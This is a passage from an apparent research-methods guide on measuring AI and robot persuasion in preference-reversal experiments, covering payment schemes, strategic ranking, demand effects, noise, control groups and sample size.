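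The final choice can no longer undo the ranking, because the ranking counts if the die lands on 1, 2 or 3. If Nadia answers truthfully and the agent doesn't change her mind, she can expect half of €2.87 plus half of €3.00, or about €2.93. Falsely ranking the notebook first costs her five cents on average. Choosing the notebook at the end when she would rather have the coffee costs her 20 cents. Neither lie gets her more from the other stage. Hascher and colleagues paid their second group this way, with an equal chance that the ratings or the later choices would count, though nobody tried to persuade participants in between.

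The protocol assumes that people treat each stage as if it were the one that counts. Nadia would break this assumption if she ranked the coffee first and then chose the notebook just to have a chance of getting either one. The protocol also assumes that her ranking doesn't affect what she can get later. If she expects the robot to offer a bonus for taking a low-ranked prize, she could gain by giving a false ranking. *I Choose For You* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk in an experiment where early answers set later payments.

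Her ranking also reflects only what she knew when she gave it. If the agent convinces her that the notebook is better and the die roll then makes the ranking count, she may get coffee she no longer wants. She still had no reason to lie when she ranked the prizes, unless she expected to be persuaded.

Finally, participants have to believe the draw is real. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy describes the concern that people who suspect deception will doubt that their choices affect their payment. Rolling a real die in front of them, with the prizes on the table, should help.

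### Do people treat each stage as if it counted?

*Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) tested the main assumption with 1,003 people online. Participants made 24 decisions in Part A and one in Part B, which repeated a question from Part A. Each part had an equal chance of paying, and Part A would pay for only one of its decisions. Just before Part B, participants learned which part would pay, so about half of them knew their last answer would count for certain.

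Random payment changed people's answers to two of the four questions the researchers tested. In one, people judged which of two pictures contained more black dots. They got 61% right in Part A and 84% right when the answer counted for certain, and their median time rose from 20 seconds to 57. The other was a choice between two gambles that would each probably pay nothing. When people chose between a sure $5 and an 80% chance of $7, random payment made no detectable difference. They took the sure money 82% of the time in Part A and 84% when the choice counted for certain.

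Choosing between coffee and a notebook takes little calculation, so it is probably more like choosing the sure $5 than counting dots. Each decision in Part A also had only a 1 in 48 chance of being paid, while each of Nadia's two stages has a 1 in 2 chance. Any distortion in her case is probably smaller, although nobody in this study tried to persuade the participants.

Experimenters who are still worried could borrow the early announcement and tell Nadia the result of the die roll after she has talked to the agent but before she chooses. That timing gives everyone the same reason to listen, and people whose final choice counts would know that it does. But about half of the participants would choose with nothing at stake. In Calford and Chakraborty's study, people in that position got 49% of the dot questions right, no better than guessing.

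Another option is to leave the ranking unpaid and always give participants the item they finally choose. In the snack experiments, unpaid ratings predicted choices as well as paid ones did, and Gneezy warns that complicated payment schemes can confuse people and produce worse answers than simple unpaid questions. This option seems a reasonable compromise for small prizes. But participants who expect an agent to offer them something might gain from ranking falsely, whereas the people rating snacks had nothing to gain from a false answer.

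### How much is at stake?

Even a real choice can mean little if switching costs the participant almost nothing. If *d* is again the gap in value between Nadia's first choice and the target, and *q* is the probability that the experimenter carries out her final choice, switching against her preference costs her *d* × *q* on average. With a gap of €0.40 and a probability of one half, this is 20 cents. If the experimenter also pays only one participant in ten, as Hascher and colleagues did online, the average cost falls to two cents, which many people would give up to avoid refusing a friendly robot.

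In theory, paying only some participants does not distort their answers, because they still do best by answering truthfully. Healy cautions that it may change behaviour in practice, but Fitzgerald favours the method because it lets researchers with small budgets recruit more people. It also allows larger prizes, such as the £97 in the donation lottery described earlier.

A small chance of a large prize may not have the same effect as a certain payment. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* describes experiments in which people divided money with someone else. With £1 to divide, it made no significant difference whether the money was real, imaginary or paid only by chance. With £5, people kept more when the money was real, and those paid by chance no longer behaved like those paid for certain.

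A ranking doesn't show how large *d* is. Nadia's first and third choices might be €0.40 or €4.00 apart, and the order would be the same. Expensive prizes don't guarantee a large gap either. Someone who never drinks coffee and already has plenty of mugs may not care which prize she gets, however much the prizes cost.

### Using cash to measure what a prize is worth

Experimenters can measure how much Nadia values a prize by offering her money instead. After her final choice, they ask whether she would rather have the notebook or €0.50, then the notebook or €1.00, and so on up to €4.00. These questions become a third part of the random draw, so they count too. If she would give up the notebook for €0.50, it was worth little to her, but if she keeps it until the offer reaches €2.50, she had a real stake in the choice. Asking the same questions about the coffee shows roughly how much more she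 values one prize than the other. The e-book experiments mentioned earlier offered only one choice, between a book and a dollar, which can show only whether the book is worth more than a dollar to the participant.

The way the questions are displayed can affect whether people answer truthfully. Healy describes an experiment he ran with Alexander Brown in which people answered truthfully when each question appeared on its own screen in random order, but not when all the questions appeared in one list. Using separate screens is impractical for hundreds of amounts but easy for eight.

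The cash questions should come after the final choice, so that thinking about prices doesn't influence it. But by then the agent may already have changed what the prizes are worth to Nadia. The experimenter can get a cleaner estimate of the usual gap by asking the comparison group the same questions.

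## How could participants or experimenters distort the result?

Paying for the ranking does not always keep people honest if they expect the agent to offer a bonus.

### Ranking falsely to collect a bonus

Suppose Omar values a box of tea at €3 and a pen at €2, and expects the robot to offer €1 for taking whichever he ranks lower. If he truthfully ranks the tea first, he can keep the tea or take the pen and the euro, and either option is worth €3 to him. If he ranks the pen first, the robot pays him €1 to take the tea, and he ends up with the tea and the euro, which are worth €4 to him. The experimenter counts him as persuaded, although he wanted the tea from the start.

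Participants can distort the result through *strategic ranking*, which means giving a false baseline ranking to profit from a later offer. It also helps them avoid penalties, since someone who has ranked his real favourite second loses nothing by obeying the robot. Strategic ranking gains him nothing when the robot only gives reasons.

How false rankings distort the result depends on who knows about the bonus when they rank. In the earlier example, 30% of people switch with the agent and 8% without it. Suppose that 20 in every 100 people who know about the bonus rank falsely. Those 20 take their real favourite at the end, so they count as switches whichever group they are in. If both groups know, the switch rates become 44% and about 26%. The measured persuasion effect falls from 22 points to about 18, because the agent can't win over someone who was going to "switch" anyway. If only the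 people due to meet the agent know, the rates are 44% and 8%, and the measured effect rises to 36 points. Experimenters should therefore give everyone the same instructions and assign the groups after the ranking.

One remedy is to keep the offer secret until participants have ranked the prizes, but this means people agree to take part without knowing about a central feature of the experiment. The secret also lasts for only one round. If participants ranked the options again before each of several attempts, they would soon learn that a low rank leads to a reward.

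Secrecy also requires new participants, and the supply can run out. For *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) recruited about 16,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. By their fifth and sixth experiments, they had nearly exhausted the pool of active workers and had to let earlier participants return. Only about 36% of the people in those two experiments were new.

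Another remedy is to let the ranking sometimes determine the prize, as in the die-roll protocol described earlier. If Omar's ranking has a one in two chance of counting, his lie costs him €1 half the time and gains him €1 the other half, so he breaks even. With four prizes, lying is more attractive. Suppose Nadia expects a €0.50 bonus for taking her third choice, and moves the coffee down to third place. If the final choice counts, she gets the coffee and the bonus, worth €3.50, instead of the notebook and the bonus, worth €3.10. If the ranking counts, she loses only 10 cents on average, because the experimenter may not draw the coffee. For an honest ranking to earn her more, the ranking would have to count more than four times in five, which would leave little at stake in her final choice.

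Choosing the target at random from all four prizes removes the incentive to misreport the ranking, because the ranking no longer affects the offer. However, for about 100 of every 400 participants, the agent will promote the prize they already ranked first, so they can't switch to it. Leaving each participant's favourite out of the draw would avoid this but bring the incentive back, since Nadia could gain by moving the coffee out of first place.

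Experimenters can also tell participants what to prefer. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the researchers gave each person a set of values to act on, such as liking one feature of a policy proposal and disliking another. Before a persuader sent any messages, they checked each person's first choice against those values and excluded anyone whose choice didn't fit. This makes false rankings easy to spot, but participants who change their choice are giving up a preference the experimenters assigned them a few minutes earlier.

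### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants may also change their choice to help the researcher. This is a *demand effect*, a change in behaviour caused by participants guessing what the experimenter hopes to see. In a preference-reversal test, Nadia says she likes the coffee, a robot praises the notebook, and someone asks her to choose again, so she can easily guess that the experimenter hopes she will switch.

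Participants often work out what a study is about. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, 73% of participants named the creators' effect on political attitudes as one likely aim. Knowing the aim doesn't prove that they acted on it, so the researchers also looked at behavioural data, including donations and turnout records. The turnout records were a useful check because 28% of participants had reported voting when they had not.

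De Quidt and colleagues measured demand effects by creating them on purpose. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they used 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money or making a risky investment. In the investment task, for example, they told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to invest more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to invest less. If the unspoken hints in an ordinary experiment influence people less than these explicit statements do, the average undistorted choice must lie between the two groups' averages.

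With this "weak" wording, the averages differed by only 0.13 standard deviations across the tasks, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. With a "strong" wording, the experimenters told participants that they would "do us a favor" by giving or investing more, or less. The gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

The same method can bound a persuasion effect. The lowest plausible effect is the switch rate among people who met the agent and heard that the researchers expected few switches, minus the rate among people who met no agent and heard that the researchers expected many. Swapping the two messages gives the highest plausible effect. The table applies de Quidt and colleagues' averages to the invented switch rates of 30% and 8%. When 30% of people switch, one standard deviation is about 46 percentage points, so 0.13 standard deviations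 is about 6 points and 0.6 is about 27.5.

| Wording | Switch rate with agent | Switch rate without agent | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 27% to 33% | 6% to 10% | 17 to 27 points |
| Strong | 16% to 44% | 0% to 16% | 0 to 44 points |

A 22-point effect is much larger than the weak wording could produce, but the strong wording could explain all of it. The weak wording is probably the fairer test because few experimenters ask for a result as a favour, although a robot that pleads with people to take the notebook may come close to doing so.

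Real rewards offer only limited protection against participants trying to please the experimenter. De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded about as much to the researchers' wishes when their choices earned real money as when the money was imaginary. In a key-pressing task, however, strongly worded statements of those wishes moved unpaid participants about 3.5 times as much as paid ones. The researchers estimated that participants in that task valued pleasing the experimenter as much as a 20% increase in pay.

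Most later evidence is also reassuring. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This changed what people believed about the study but had no detectable effect on what they did. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (2024), Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues tried to make well-known results disappear by asking the two groups they were comparing to change their behaviour in opposite directions. For example, people usually overvalue a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average. Students who were asked to offer less for it still offered $1.74.

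Winichakul and colleagues' requests to participants did not eliminate any of the effects the researchers expected to find. But in the larger online samples, the requests created a false difference where earlier research predicted none. A finding that an agent has no effect may therefore be easier to distort than a finding that it has a large one.

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. The average hides a lot of variation, however. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated such cues. The average shift towards the hypothesis was 0.21 standard deviations, but the predicted range for a single result ran from 0.89 towards it to 0.46 away from it. Some people may resent being pushed,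 and in a persuasion experiment they could make an effective agent look useless.

### When someone else is in the room

The World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* points out that De Quidt and colleagues' participants never met the researchers and had very little at stake. One task was to divide a single dollar. Nadia, however, may be sitting opposite the person who built the robot.

*“Yours is Better!”* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports on face-to-face interviews with 450 men in Bangalore, some of them students and the rest rickshaw drivers. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and said that one used her new video player. The men who expressed a preference favoured that phone by about 2.5 to 1. When a foreign interviewer spoke to the drivers through a translator, the ratio was 5 to 1.

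In a second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad video. When the foreign interviewer said it was hers, 27 of 50 did. These men were stating an opinion aloud and gave up nothing by being polite, so the result probably overstates what would happen with a real prize. It is still a good reason for the experimenter to leave the room and let Nadia choose in private.

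It is harder to say whether politeness towards the robot distorts the result. If Nadia takes the notebook to please the experimenter, she wouldn't make the same switch outside the laboratory. But if she takes it because refusing the robot felt rude, a robot in a shop might affect her in the same way. In that case the robot really did influence her, though the reasons it gave had little to do with it.

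Experimenters can also reduce their own part in the procedure. *Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?* (2023) describes an experiment run once by a human and once mostly by a scripted robot, in the hope of making sessions more consistent. For a persuasion study, written instructions on a screen are probably safer, since participants might assume that a robot experimenter was on the persuading robot's side.

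### The robot may change how honest people are

A robot's presence can also affect whether people cheat. *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours* (Petisca, 2020) used a game in which cheating was easy and the researchers could not tell which individuals had cheated. Participants silently guessed whether the top or the bottom of a virtual die would show the higher number, threw the die, and then reported their guess. Higher numbers counted towards a reward. Honest players should report the higher side about half the time. If a group reports it 65% of the time, its members probably lied after 30% of their wrong guesses, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

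Petisca found significant cheating when the reward was money but not when it was chocolates, which suggests that a cash bonus may tempt people more than the prizes themselves. A robot that only looked at participants reduced cheating, but one that also made small talk did not. In another experiment, people cheated as much at home with a video of a watching robot as they did alone. A robot that noticed and reacted to what participants were doing reduced cheating over the course of the game. Petisca used two different robots across these experiments, so their results are only loosely comparable.

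A robot's effect on cheating matters if one group meets a robot and the other doesn't. In a memory task with cash rewards, people on their own might secretly write down the answers and need no advice. People with a robot watching might be afraid to do this, so they would forget more and accept more of its suggestions. The experimenter would mistake the difference for persuasion. Giving the comparison group a silent robot may not solve the problem, because Petisca's silent robot discouraged cheating and the chatty one didn't. The talkative control robot suggested earlier is a closer match to the persuading robot.

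### Cheating and inattention online

Looking things up is mostly a problem in tasks with right answers, because participants can't look up which prize they prefer. Suppose an agent recommends an answer and a participant switches to it after searching online and finding that it is correct. The switch will be attributed to the agent even though the search helped to cause it. If the agent recommends a wrong answer, a participant who rejects it after searching will seem hard to persuade. Experimenters can write questions that have no published answer, set a time limit and record when someone leaves the browser page, but they can't detect searches on a participant's phone.

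Participants may also have a chatbot complete the study for them, in which case the experiment measures how well one language model persuades another. Bots that click at random distort the result more predictably. With four prizes, they pick the target a quarter of the time in every group. If 10% of participants are such bots, the switch rate falls from 30% to 29.5% in the persuasion group and rises from 8% to 9.7% in the control group. The persuasion effect therefore shrinks by a tenth, from 22 to 19.8 percentage points.

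Common checks catch only some of these distortions. De Quidt and colleagues used a paragraph that seemed to ask which news sites people liked but contained an instruction to tick two particular boxes. About 10% of the Mechanical Turk workers failed, compared with about 65% of a panel chosen to resemble the US population. This check tests attention but can't confirm that a participant is human, because a chatbot that reads the whole paragraph could pass. Removing inattentive people also doesn't remove demand effects. In the panel, those who passed were significantly more responsive to the researchers' stated wishes than those who failed, perhaps because they had read them.

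Researchers can stop people taking part twice by marking their accounts and blocking them from later studies. De Quidt and colleagues did this, but a server error let some people back in. Dropping repeat participants hardly changed their results. Repeat participation could matter more in a preference-reversal test, because anyone who returns already knows about the bonus.

### Removing people after the agent has spoken

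Removing participants who fail an attention check can bias the result if the check comes after the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the agent can then affect who stays in the data. Suppose 100 people hear the agent and 30 switch. Another 20 find it so dull that they stop paying attention, keep their first choice and fail a check at the end. Removing them raises the switch rate from 30% to 37.5% (30 of 80). The comparison group had no conversation to lose interest in, so its rate stays at 8%. The measured effect rises from 22 points to 29.5, although no more people switched.

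In their donation experiment, Maier and colleagues used two attention checks and a bot test to screen out eight people before the study continued. Excluding people at that stage cannot bias the comparison. They later removed 28 of the remaining 600, mostly because of technical problems. They could not match 11 of these 28 with another human, which could happen only in the part of the study that needed human pairs. That number is too small to matter much here, but if waiting for a partner had driven away many impatient people, those who talked to a human would have been more patient, as a group, than those who talked to the chatbot.

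Experimenters can guard against distortion from dropout by reporting how many people dropped out of each group and repeating the analysis with everyone originally assigned to a group. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 2% of participants dropped out on average, and the rate did not differ between groups that received different messages.

### What experimenters can bend

Experimenters who look at a ranking before they pick the target can favour the agent without intending to. Less obviously, they can also bias the result through their choice of targets for the comparison group, which are used only in the analysis because nobody promotes anything to that group. Suppose 14% of the comparison group move to their second choice and 8% to their third. If the agent promoted second choices to the people who seemed easiest to persuade, but the experimenter counts only moves to third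 choices in the comparison group, the estimated persuasion effect could be up to 6 percentage points too high. Software can prevent this by fixing everyone's target, in both groups, as soon as they submit their ranking.

In a Wizard of Oz experiment, the hidden operator who chooses the robot's lines has even more freedom to influence the result. She may wait longer for an answer or pick a warmer reply when she knows the robot is supposed to succeed. But she can do her job without knowing the condition. She can listen to Nadia and press a button for "refused" or "asked a question", and software can select the robot's next line. If she can't hear the robot, she also won't know what it is promoting unless Nadia mentions it.

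Researchers can raise the risk of a false alarm through the choices they make during the analysis. If they try five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Five exclusion rules applied to the same data will give similar answers, so the chance is lower than 23% but still above 5%.

*Preregistration* limits this freedom. Researchers publish their plan, including the target rule, the exclusions and the main comparison, before collecting the data. Readers can then see any later changes. Maier and colleagues preregistered their attention checks and labelled the statistical tests they had not planned. They also had to handle an error that a plan was unlikely to cover. A faulty entry screen let eight people divide £100 when the prize was £97. They treated these answers as £97 and reported that the original figures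 gave the same results.

### Hiding the aim and explaining it afterwards

Good design often requires experimenters to hide something. If they told Nadia at the start that the robot would promote her third choice, she could rank strategically or decide to resist on principle. They can avoid this by withholding the information or giving a false explanation. Petisca told participants that the die game was about predicting the future and whether a reward affected this ability, because people who knew the study was about cheating would probably have played honestly.

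False explanations also harm later studies, because participants learn to doubt what researchers tell them. Maier and colleagues promised everyone that there was no deception, yet only 64% of the people advised by a human believed that they had talked to one. It is therefore better to withhold the aim than to lie about it. De Quidt and colleagues stated opposite expectations truthfully by referring only to "participants who are shown these instructions", since they did expect each version of the instructions to push people in the direction it named.

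*Debriefing* is the explanation participants receive at the end. Before giving it, the experimenter should ask Nadia what she thought the study was about, because afterwards she will already know. The debriefing should then tell her which prize the robot was promoting and why nobody told her earlier. It should also reveal any hidden operator and correct anything false the agent told her. The experimenter may let her exchange the prize, and can ask her not to discuss the study with friends who might take part.

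Correcting false or one-sided information matters more when the subject is more serious than a notebook. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people discussed public policy, finance or health with a language model, and every group received only partial information. At the end they watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory comprehension quiz, which made it harder to skip the explanation.

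Debriefing can also distort the result if participants may withdraw their data after learning the truth about the study. Those who withdraw because they feel tricked are likely to be people who switched. If 10 of the 30 switchers in a group of 100 withdraw, the switch rate drops from 30% to 22%, so experimenters should publish the number of withdrawals in each group.

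## How many people would have switched anyway?

Nadia might rank the coffee first and then choose the notebook fifteen minutes later, even if nobody had mentioned the notebook. A difference between a person's two answers that nobody caused is called *choice noise*. In the running example, 8% of the comparison group switched to their third choice, but that figure was invented. Results from experiments in which people answer the same question twice suggest that the real figure can be much higher.

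### How often people change their answers

In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023) analysed an experiment in which 142 people made 91 choices between pairs of gambles, then faced the same 91 choices again about two weeks later. Part of each person's pay came from playing out one of the gambles. On average, participants changed just over 29% of their answers. Most of the earlier studies that Kovalenko and colleagues cite found rates between 20% and 30%.

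However, the more popular gamble was the same on both occasions in 87 of the 91 pairs, because about as many people switched in one direction as in the other. These switches don't cancel out in a preference-reversal test, because it counts only switches to the target option.

People change their answers most often when the options are close in value. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 80 people faced the same pairs of gambles three times. When the average payouts differed by $7.25 or less, people gave inconsistent answers in more than 33% of cases. When they differed by $15 or more, the figure was below 7%. In the paper's new experiment, 103 students saw each of 37 pairs four times in one session. They changed their answer at least once in 18.8% of cases, and only three students were consistent throughout. *Tradeoffs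 and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30% as gambles became harder to compare.

The highest of these rates comes from *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, a survey in which participants could pick one of two health services or neither. Only 57.9% of choices were the same when participants answered the question again.

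There is less evidence about ordinary goods. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed data from 30 people who said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. Participants picked the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The mismatches could come from noise, from the difference between pricing and choosing, or both. Some researchers take such mismatches as a sign that one of the two questions gives biased answers, while *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models the mismatches that noisy answers would produce.

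Zylberberg and colleagues' data also include 60 pairs of snacks that each person saw twice. People were less likely to repeat their choice when more trials separated the two showings, which suggests that their preferences drifted even within a single session.

None of these figures can replace a comparison group in Nadia's experiment. She chooses only a few minutes after ranking the prizes and probably remembers her ranking, so she may be more consistent than people who choose between gambles two weeks apart. But the experimenters deliberately picked prizes of similar value, which makes her choice hard and may make her less consistent.

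### A simple model of noise

Suppose that what each prize feels worth to Nadia varies a little from moment to moment. She usually prefers the coffee, but she takes the notebook if it happens to appeal to her more when she chooses. A common way to describe this is the *logit model*, in which the probability that she picks option B over a better option A is

P(B over A) = 1/(1 + exp(*d*))

Here *d* is the gap in value between the two options, measured in units of noise rather than in euros as before. If the gap is zero, she picks each option half the time. As the gap grows, she picks B less often.

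In the earlier examples, the coffee was worth €3.00 to Nadia, the mug €2.80 and the notebook €2.60. If one unit of noise is 20 cents, the mug is one unit behind the coffee and the notebook is two. Suppose an agent's arguments can make either the mug or the notebook seem 10 cents more valuable, which is a push of 0.5 units.

| Target option | Gap (*d*) | Chosen over coffee without a push | Chosen over coffee with a push of 0.5 | Persuasion effect |
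|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (second choice) | 1 | 27% | 38% | 11 points |
| Notebook (third choice) | 2 | 12% | 18% | 6 points |

The agent is equally persuasive in both rows, but its measured effect is almost twice as large when it promotes the mug. Two studies can therefore report different persuasion effects just because one promoted second choices and the other third choices.

Odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, make a fairer comparison. In this model, a push of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65 whichever prize the agent promotes. The invented rates of 30% and 8% correspond to a much stronger push of about 1.6 units, or 32 cents.

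If the agent's push puts nobody off, most of the "persuaded" participants in either experiment would have made the same choice without it. The table shows that 38 in every 100 people take the mug, and 27 of those 38 would have taken it anyway. For the notebook, the figure is 12 of 18.

These percentages are for a choice between two prizes. When Nadia can also choose the mug or the socks, she picks the notebook about 9% of the time without persuasion and 14% with it.

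In the model, inconsistency is accidental. Some economists argue that people vary their answers on purpose because they like to randomise, but this is probably a minor source of false switches. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people sometimes randomise when given an explicit option, especially when they are nearly indifferent, but the mixtures they chose did not match how often they picked each gamble in repeated choices. When randomising meant paying for a coin flip, they did it only 4.5% of the time.

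### Why first choices lose some of their lead

Nadia may have ranked the coffee first partly because she likes it and partly because it happened to appeal to her at that moment. That extra appeal may fade before she answers again. On average, then, options at the top of a ranking place a little lower the next time, and those near the bottom place a little higher. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

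Suppose that 100 people really prefer the coffee to the mug by one unit of noise, and rank just these two prizes. About 73 put the coffee first and 27 put the mug first. When they choose again, with no agent present, 27% of the first group move to the mug and 73% of the second group move to the coffee. That is just under 20 people in each direction, or 39 in total. If an agent had promoted whichever prize each person ranked lower, all 39 would have counted as switches, including nearly 20 people who had moved to the prize they really preferred.

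With a gap of two units, 21 of the 100 would change their answers. The 29% in Kovalenko and colleagues' experiment falls between these two cases.

If everyone has the same probability *p* of choosing one of two options each time, the share who change their answer is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Kovalenko and colleagues used this formula to predict, from the first round of choices alone, how many people would change their choice in each pair of gambles. It worked well when most people preferred the same gamble, but predicted too many changes when opinion was evenly divided, probably because people differ in what they like. If half of a group always chooses coffee and half always chooses tea, the formula predicts that 50% will change their answer, but nobody does. Experimenters therefore have to ask the same people twice to measure choice noise.

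*The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* gives an example of regression with real snacks. In the first session, participants did a training task meant to make certain snacks more appealing, then made each choice twice. In one experiment, at a later follow-up, people picked these snacks in 80% of the choices where they had picked them both times, and in 24% of the choices where they had rejected them both times. In another experiment, the figures were 79% and 32%. If the training had worn off by then, the snacks would have become less popular, so that can't explain why people chose ones they had twice rejected. A robot that promoted those snacks just before the follow-up might have got credit for all of these switches to snacks they had rejected.

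Graded measures have the same problem. The robot in the experiment described earlier promoted whichever option had received the least money. Some options probably came last partly by chance, so participants would tend to give them more the second time even without the robot. Regression to the mean can also create a false result when people rank some options, choose between two of them and rank them all again.

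Experimenters can reduce the noise by asking for the ranking twice before the agent speaks and keeping only people who name the same favourite both times. Excluding the others cannot bias the comparison if it happens before the groups are assigned. But as the snack results show, some people will change their minds even after two consistent answers, so experimenters still need a comparison group. Random assignment gives both groups about the same amount of random error in their rankings, and subtracting one switch rate from the other removes its effect on average.

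### Which comparison group?

All of the comparison groups below account for choice noise, as long as their members rank and choose in the same way as the people the agent tries to persuade. The groups differ in what else they remove from the estimated persuasion effect.

| What the comparison group meets | What the comparison removes besides noise | What could explain the remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
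| No agent | Nothing | The agent's presence, conversation, request or reasons |
| A silent agent | The agent's presence | Its conversation, request or reasons |
| A neutral agent that talks about something else | Its presence and the experience of a conversation | Its request or reasons |
| An agent that only says "Please take the notebook" | Its presence and the awkwardness of refusing | Its reasons and the longer conversation |
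| An agent that promotes the opposite option | Its presence, and the pressure that comes with any recommendation | The push towards the target plus the push away from it |
| A human who makes the same case | Whatever a human persuader would also achieve | Anything particular to the artificial agent |

*The robot made me do it*, the balloon experiment described earlier, had control groups of people who played alone and people who played beside a silent robot. The typical player whom the robot encouraged pumped 1.23 times as often as someone playing alone and 1.22 times as often as someone beside the silent robot. The silent robot's presence made almost no difference, so it was a good control for the total number of pumps. However, it may not have been completely neutral. After a balloon burst, people playing alone became more cautious, while those beside the silent robot showed no clear change.

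Comparing against an agent that promotes the opposite option can make persuasion look stronger than it is. In Nadia's experiment, that agent would argue for the coffee. If it is as persuasive as the agent promoting the notebook, it widens the gap from 2 units to 2.5 and reduces the share who choose the notebook over the coffee from 12% to about 8%. The difference between the groups is then about 11 points, but the agent promoting the notebook causes only 6 of them.

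*Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) shows why it helps to include a group with no agent as well. In its version of the balloon game, 60 people played beside a robot that encouraged risk, 61 beside one that discouraged it and 51 with no robot. Players with the discouraging robot pumped about 37% less than those with no robot. The encouraging robot had no detectable effect, with the estimate ranging from 14% fewer pumps to 8% more. If the researchers had compared only the two robots, they would have found a large difference and might have concluded that both influenced players.

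This result also conflicts with the earlier study, in which encouragement increased risk-taking. The incentives differed, since each pump earned a penny in the first study but only improved the player's chance of winning a voucher in the second. The first result was probably also less certain than it looked. Its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated, was about a sixth of the second study's, although the groups were similar in size. Gummerum and colleagues used a method that allows for larger differences between players.

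Comparing an agent's full pitch with a bare request shows whether its reasons matter. Researchers can also keep the suggestion the same and vary its delivery, as Chidambaram and colleagues did with a robot in *Designing Persuasive Robots*. They found that body language helped more than vocal cues. This shows that delivery mattered, but not how many people would have chosen the suggested option without the suggestion.

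Comparing a robot with a human persuader shows whether people respond differently to robots, but not how many would have switched anyway. In the cookie experiment by Lebrun and colleagues, added money put people off whether a robot or a human made the offer. Without the human, a reader might have thought that people were suspicious only of robots. If Nadia's robot and a human salesperson produce the same switch rate, both may be persuasive or neither may be. Only a group that meets no persuader can show which is true.

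A neutral agent, such as the talkative control robot suggested earlier, seems the best single comparison group for most preference-reversal tests. Adding a second group with no agent would show whether the neutral agent itself affects choices. But each extra group needs more participants, and many robot experiments already have too few.

### How many participants are enough?

Chance also affects who ends up in each group. With 100 people per group and switch rates of 30% and 8%, the estimated persuasion effect is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 32 points. With 30 people per group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 41 points, so the agent's effect might be anywhere from very small to very large.

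Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and a 20% risk of missing a real effect of the size they are looking for. The second figure corresponds to 80% *power*, the probability that the experiment will detect that effect. *Have I Got the Power?* (2022), a guide for robotics researchers, traces this balance to the statistician Jacob Cohen. If the true switch rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

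*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the two accepted risks. Suppose 20% of people would switch anyway, which is plausible given the repeat-choice studies, and the agent raises this to 35%. Then each group needs *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 135 people.

With only 30 people per group, the experiment would have 80% power only if the switch rate rose from 20% to roughly 53%. If the true rise were from 20% to 35%, the experiment would detect it only about a quarter of the time. It would also exaggerate the effect whenever it detected it, because with groups this small, a difference usually has to exceed about 22 points to be statistically significant, and the true difference is 15. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see the exaggerated estimates but not the experiments that failed to detect the effect.

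*How big a sample do I need?* illustrates the problem with simulated data from two groups, one with a slightly higher true average. With 10 people per group, the sample averages varied so much that the better group sometimes had the lower one. The averages became more stable only at about 80 people per group.

Promoting a person's third choice instead of their second makes each switch more meaningful, but it requires a much larger experiment. In the two-prize model, researchers would need about 290 people per group to detect a push of 0.5 units towards the second choice, and about 500 to detect the same push towards the third.

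### How large are the robot experiments?

Robot experiments are rarely this large. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers 84 studies, with a median of 36 participants each. An experiment that split 36 people into two equal groups could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reached about 62%. *Have I Got the Power?* found that most papers at recent conferences on human–robot interaction did not report a power analysis.

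The next table applies the formula to individual experiments, including *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (Ren et al., 2022) and *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), in which people could open a door for a robot. The last column shows how far the switch rate would have to rise from 20% for a comparison of two groups of that size to have 80% power. The figures for the smallest groups are rough.

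| Experiment | Participants | People per group | Detectable rise from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | 32 | 8, if evenly split | To about 77% |
| Ren et al. | 38 | 9 or 10, if evenly split | To about 74% |
| *Vid2Real HRI* | 26 | 13 | To about 68% |
| Hashemian and colleagues, rewards and punishments | 90 | 30, if evenly split | To about 53% |
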